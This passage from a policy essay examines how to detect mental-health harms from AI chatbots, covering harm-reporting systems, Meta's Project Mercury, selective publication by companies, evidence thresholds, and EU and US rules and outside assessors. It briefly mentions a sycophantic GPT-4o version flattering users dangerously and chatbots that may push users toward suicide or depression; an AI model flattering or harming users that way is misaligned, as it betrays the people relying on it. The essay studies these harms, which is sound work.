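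People can withdraw permission, and someone who is becoming paranoid may be especially likely to do so. The center should therefore publish how many people withdraw from each group. If many more withdraw from the group with the new version, diagnoses in that group will be undercounted, and the withdrawals may themselves be an early warning.

### Proposals for AI

AI researchers have borrowed several parts of this system. In a June 2026 version of their paper, Dai, Raji and colleagues propose collecting reports about a particular AI system, looking for patterns and linking each pattern to an action. In their example for ChatGPT, widespread reports of dangerous flattery would lead OpenAI to restore the previous model. They wrote that they knew of no such system in mainstream use for AI.

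*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests extending the Yellow Card scheme, which British patients and doctors use to report side effects of medicines, to mental health harms from AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommends learning from reporting systems in other fields. These schemes could reveal unexpected harms, but they would have the same weaknesses as VAERS.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) comes closer to the sample plan. It calls for continuous monitoring with a separate baseline for each age group, because longer sessions might be a healthy sign in adults but a sign of dependency in teenagers. It would also let one severe incident raise an alarm when many mild ones would not, and it requires evaluators who are financially independent of AI companies. A rule based on severity makes sense for malfunctions, but it would fail for depression or loneliness,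 where the harm consists of a very large number of cases that each look ordinary.

Health outcomes are the hardest part to add to monitoring. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) says that monitoring should ideally include them in the long term, but that this may be limited because different organizations hold the data. Progress on even basic reporting is uneven, according to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed how 13 organizations publicly document the effects of their models.

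Companies could test a monitoring plan on old data before relying on it. The vaccine researchers fed old records into their system week by week and found that it would have detected the link between RotaShield and intussusception. OpenAI could do the same with conversations from early 2025, if it still has them and users' privacy settings allow it. This test would show whether a fixed indicator would have raised an alarm about the late-March version of GPT-4o, which was also sycophantic but drew no comparable protest. It would also show how many false alarms the indicator would have raised in the months before.

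## Who holds the data and how much evidence should be enough to act

A company has little to gain from checking whether its product makes people depressed. Critics will distrust a reassuring result because the company produced it, and plaintiffs may use a worrying one against it in court. Outside researchers have better reasons to check, but they cannot see the usage records or change the product for a random group of users.

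*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies can distort the evidence without fraud, for example by publishing only their favorable studies. Suppose a feature worsens mood by 0.03 SD, and a company runs many studies of it, each with a standard error of 0.03 SD. About one study in six will show an improvement by chance. If the company publishes only those, the published studies will show an average improvement of about 0.016 SD.

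Companies can also require different standards of evidence for benefits and harms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta once published research in which a p-value below 0.1 counted as evidence of a benefit to well-being. In the experiments on the 2020 US election, researchers adjusted p-values for the number of tests. One experiment found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6 percent. The adjustment raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, so the result did not count as significant. The stricter rule was sensible, and outside academics had the final say on it, but Meta should have applied it to its research on benefits too.

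### Project Mercury

In 2019, Meta began a research project, code-named Mercury, on how its apps affect well-being, polarization, news consumption and daily social life. Working with the survey firm Nielsen, its scientists tested what happens when people stop using Facebook. The findings became public in November 2025 in court filings by US school districts suing Meta and other platforms. According to internal documents quoted in a Reuters report in Carrier Management, people who stopped for a week "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison".

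According to the plaintiffs, Meta then stopped further work, published nothing and told its own staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. One staff researcher allegedly insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another worried that staying silent about the results would make Meta look like the tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful. The plaintiffs also say that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

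Meta gives a different reason for stopping the study. LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025) quotes Meta spokesman Andy Stone as saying the study was a pilot for a larger project and was meant to overcome expectation effects. Stone said it failed because it showed only that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better after quitting. Meta asked the court to strike the underlying documents, which were not public when the filings appeared.

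Stone's objection is scientifically reasonable, and it also applies to the trial by Castelo and colleagues that blocked mobile internet. But if Meta found an improvement only among people who already thought Facebook was bad for them, it could have published that comparison. Other teams running such trials would have learned from it, including how large expectation effects are.

Meta also helped carry out a partial solution in autumn 2020, when Allcott and colleagues had their control group leave Facebook for a week too and still found a small improvement in mood. That result counts against Meta's implied claim that the pilot's failure was a good reason to drop the question. But Meta paid for the larger study and had agreed not to block the results, which counts against the idea that it wanted no answer at all.

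Meta's silence about Mercury probably did little to delay the detection of harm to adults, since an independent trial published in 2020 had already found that people felt less depressed after a month off Facebook. Congress would also have learned little about teenage girls from a one-week study unless it included a lot of them. The greater harm may be to later research, because a company that concludes from this case that internal studies end up in court may decide not to run them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe allegations by four Meta employees that company lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data on children who used its virtual reality products. Meta has said that any deletions of such data were to protect children's privacy.

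### Independence by permission

The academics in the 2020 partnership negotiated terms that would have prevented a repeat of Mercury. They had final authority over the analysis plan, the analysis and the text of the papers, and Meta could not block any result. They took no money from the company. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes this as full operational and intellectual independence.

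Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism, spent three years as the independent observer of Meta's 2020 US election research partnership with academics and sat in on more than 500 hours of meetings. He concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but that the partnership was not a model for others, because it offered "independence by permission". In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he explains that Meta paid for the research and kept the raw data on individual users. The academics could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let the academics invent new features to test.

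Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. An academic team once asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After a journal had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the academics could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

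Meta also influenced which results the public saw first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to show large effects. This had an innocent reason: experiments are quicker to analyze. But the first four papers led to headlines suggesting that Facebook was not to blame for polarization, while a broader study of what people see on the platform was still unfinished.

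The academics could not make Meta repeat the study in another country or year. Under similar terms, an AI company could not suppress the result of a holdout, but it could still choose never to run one.

### Why slow evidence suits companies

Orben and Matias argue that the delay sustains itself. Companies spend too little on safety research, which leaves the work to independent scientists who lack money and data. Those scientists cannot produce good causal evidence in time, so governments struggle to regulate. Companies that expect no regulation then have even less reason to pay for safety research. In the University of Cambridge summary, Matias adds that some executives allegedly won't pay for work on safety until they see particular kinds of causal proof, and won't pay for the studies that could provide that proof either.

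The timing of research funding lengthens the delay. In *The fight to keep big tech in check*, Orben (2025) writes that she gets grants only once public concern about a technology has reached a critical level. By then, the public wants answers at once, but good data take years to collect. TikTok gained 17.7 million monthly users in the UK, 26 percent of the population, within two years of its UK launch.

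Besides registries where the public can report harms, Orben and Matias suggest adding information about digital technology to existing registries, such as mortality records. If coroners asked the same questions about chatbots after every suicide, researchers could at least count the deaths in which a chatbot was involved. They would still need a comparison group to learn whether chatbots had caused or prevented any suicides.

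Orben and Matias's more controversial proposal is "minimum viable evidence". Normally, scientists have to establish that a product causes harm before anyone tests remedies. Orben and Matias would let policymakers and researchers start testing remedies on weaker evidence and learn about the harm from the results. For example, if a time limit improves teenagers' sleep in a randomised trial, the result identifies a remedy and is also evidence that long sessions were reducing their sleep. Panels of the public or of affected communities could set the evidence threshold, as could groups of experts, which Orben and Matias call "science courts".

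The threshold would be lower for a company that obstructs research or hides its own tests, because secrecy can be evidence of harm even though it does not change what a product does to people. Suppose 30 percent of new features are harmful, and a company has studied them all. It publishes 80 percent of its reassuring results but only 20 percent of its worrying ones. Of every 100 features, it withholds results for 24 harmful ones and 14 harmless ones, so 63 percent of the features with unpublished results are harmful. Silence is much weaker evidence if the company has never studied its features, and a small firm without a research budget could face the same low threshold as a large one with something to hide.

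### The case for strong evidence first

Acting on weak evidence produces many false alarms when most features are harmless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new features are harmful, and a study detects 80 percent of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It will flag about 88 features, of which about 48 are harmless. With a looser threshold that catches 95 percent of harmful features but also flags 20 percent of harmless ones, 80 percent of the flagged features will be harmless. A regulator that banned every flagged feature would mostly ban harmless ones, and people might stop paying attention to its warnings.

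*Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) warns that policies based on overstated evidence can be ineffective, do unintended harm and damage trust in science. It examines three American reports on social media and teenagers from 2023 and 2024. The reports cited similar kinds of research, but fewer than 1 percent of the sources overlapped, and the conclusions differed. The Surgeon General's office wanted to limit children's access, while the National Academies cautioned against strict age limits.

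Part of that disagreement is about the burden of proof. The Surgeon General's office found too little evidence to conclude that social media is safe enough for children, and the National Academies found too little to conclude that it changes children's health at the population level. These findings can both be true of the same studies, but weak evidence is a reason to restrict a product if it has to be proved safe and to leave it alone if it has to be proved harmful.

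Early estimates tend to be too high, as they were in the first experiments on leaving Facebook. A government that acts early can also make it harder to find out whether it was right, as Australia did by applying its social media ban for under-16s everywhere at once.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that calls for evidence-based policy are often a pretext for delay. That argument is a good reason to be suspicious when a company asks for more evidence while withholding its data, but it does not strengthen weak evidence.

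People who demand strong evidence also have to accept the kind that fits the question. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* points out that critics of social media are mainly worried about what happens when everyone uses it. A government that accepted only trials of individuals could wait decades without getting evidence about that.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of a false alarm

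Suppose 300 million people use a chatbot with a new, warmer personality. The personality may raise the share of users with depression by two percentage points, lower it by two points or have no effect. Outside researchers need two years to find out without the company's help, while the company can find out in one year with a randomised test. The table shows how many more person-years of depression each decision causes than the best decision in hindsight.

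| Decision | If it raises depression | If it has no effect | If it lowers depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it for everyone and wait two years | 12 million | 0 | 0 |
| Keep it for all but a random 1% and test for a year | 5.94 million | 0 | 60,000 |
| Withdraw it from all but a random 1% and test for a year | 60,000 | 0 | 5.94 million |
| Withdraw it from everyone and wait two years | 0 | 0 | 12 million |

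Suppose the evidence so far suggests a 30 percent chance of harm and a 20 percent chance of benefit. Keeping the personality for everyone then causes an average of 3.6 million extra person-years of depression, and withdrawing it from everyone causes 2.4 million. The average falls to 1.8 million with a test in which most people keep it, and to 1.2 million with one in which most people lose it.

Very weak evidence is enough to justify the test in which most people keep the personality. If outcomes are measured in depression, this test is better than waiting unless a benefit is about 100 times as likely as a harm. This supports Orben and Matias's concept of minimum viable evidence, which would lower the evidence needed to test a remedy, but not to ban a product.

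Withdrawing the personality from almost everyone is harder to justify. It prevents about 0.6 million more person-years of depression than the other test, but 294 million more people go without something they may like, or about 500 people for each person-year prevented. If each of them values the personality at a dollar a month, preventing one person-year of depression costs $6,000. If harm and benefit are equally likely, withdrawing the personality prevents no depression on average.

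A false alarm would do far more harm if it led to the withdrawal of a whole chatbot. People would lose help with their work and medical questions, a loss that is not included in the table. Some would lose a treatment as useful as the AI program that Shoshani and colleagues tested on anxious students, and many of those people might end up on a waiting list. The mistake might also go unnoticed, because nobody can measure a product's benefits while it is out of use.

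The table also assumes that the effect appears within a year and ends when the feature is removed. Neither is true of a suicide, so a company should remove a feature that seems to encourage suicide on much weaker evidence than it would need to remove one that slightly changes average mood.

### Europe's rules

The EU's Digital Services Act has stricter rules for services that at least 10 percent of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use each month. The European Commission's *Gesetz über digitale Dienste* (2026) announced on August 31, 2026 that ChatGPT is one of them. The Commission classified it as a very large search engine because the Act has no category for chatbots. The stricter rules apply four months after the Commission notifies a company, so they will apply to OpenAI from around the end of December 2026. The Commission itself enforces these rules, while national authorities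 supervise smaller services (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

Companies in this group have to assess the risks of their services every year and before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Act explicitly includes serious harm to mental well-being among these risks. Outside auditors check compliance, and the companies have to publish the assessments and audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these documents as lengthy, legalistic and often hard to understand. The Act does not require a particular method, so OpenAI could discuss the risk of loneliness at length without measuring how lonely its users are.

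Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act could be useful because it lets approved researchers request data that a company has not made public. While the detailed rules were being drafted, researchers asked for data from companies' own A/B tests, which already have comparison groups. Approved researchers must commit to publishing their results free of charge, so null results should be published as well as alarming ones.

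*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, who said in September 2026 that regulators had not yet approved any request for non-public data under the Act. Applicants need a data management plan and a privacy assessment, and they have to apply separately for each platform. They also have to guess what data a company has, because companies' data catalogs are superficial. For most platforms, the Irish regulator makes the final decision.

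The EU AI Act addresses mental health mainly in extreme cases. It bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm, which can include psychological harm. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents to regulators. These duties could cover a chatbot that drives someone to suicide, but a two-point rise in depression involves no single incident to report. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) notes that a 2026 reform, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable for the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Those rules mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the change has little effect on ordinary chatbots.

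### American rules and outside assessors

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires companies to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the data. A rising number could mean that more users are in distress, that the service has grown, or that the company has become better at noticing distress, so a company that improved its detection might look worse than one that didn't. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without a comparison group.

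The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand information that companies would rather keep private. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC may uncover another internal study like Meta's Project Mercury this way, but it can't obtain data that a company never collected, such as surveys of users' mood.

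Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states goes further on access to data. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that an independent auditor will be able to see the raw data needed to check whether Meta has made the promised changes. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to draw up a plan to correct it. But the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data.

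AI companies have recently chosen to let in outside assessors. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations can publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

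These assessors do publish criticism. METR wrote in November that Anthropic had understated how much its research was speeding up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could have helped competitors. For mental health, Transluce may be the most promising of the four groups at OpenAI, since it has already studied how chatbots respond to users in crisis. OpenAI would still need to agree to that scope and keep a comparison group.

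| Arrangement | Is a comparison group required? | Does the company have to publish null and adverse results? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | No | It publishes risk assessments and audits, but not every study |
| EU AI Act | No | No; it reports serious incidents to regulators |
| California's SB 243 | No | No; the state publishes counts of crisis referrals |
| FTC inquiries | No | No; the agency collects documents and testimony |
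| Meta's settlement with the states | No | No; the audit reports appear to be confidential |
| Assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI | No | No; the assessors can publish, subject to redactions |

Medicine has a precedent for requiring publication. US law makes the sponsors of most drug trials register them and post the results, generally within a year of finishing, whether or not the drug worked. Many sponsors have posted results late or not at all, so a similar rule for AI companies would need enforced penalties. A publication rule alone would also give companies another reason not to run studies. Lawmakers could prevent that by also requiring a comparison group for any major new feature on a service that reaches 10 percent of the population, the threshold the DSA already uses.
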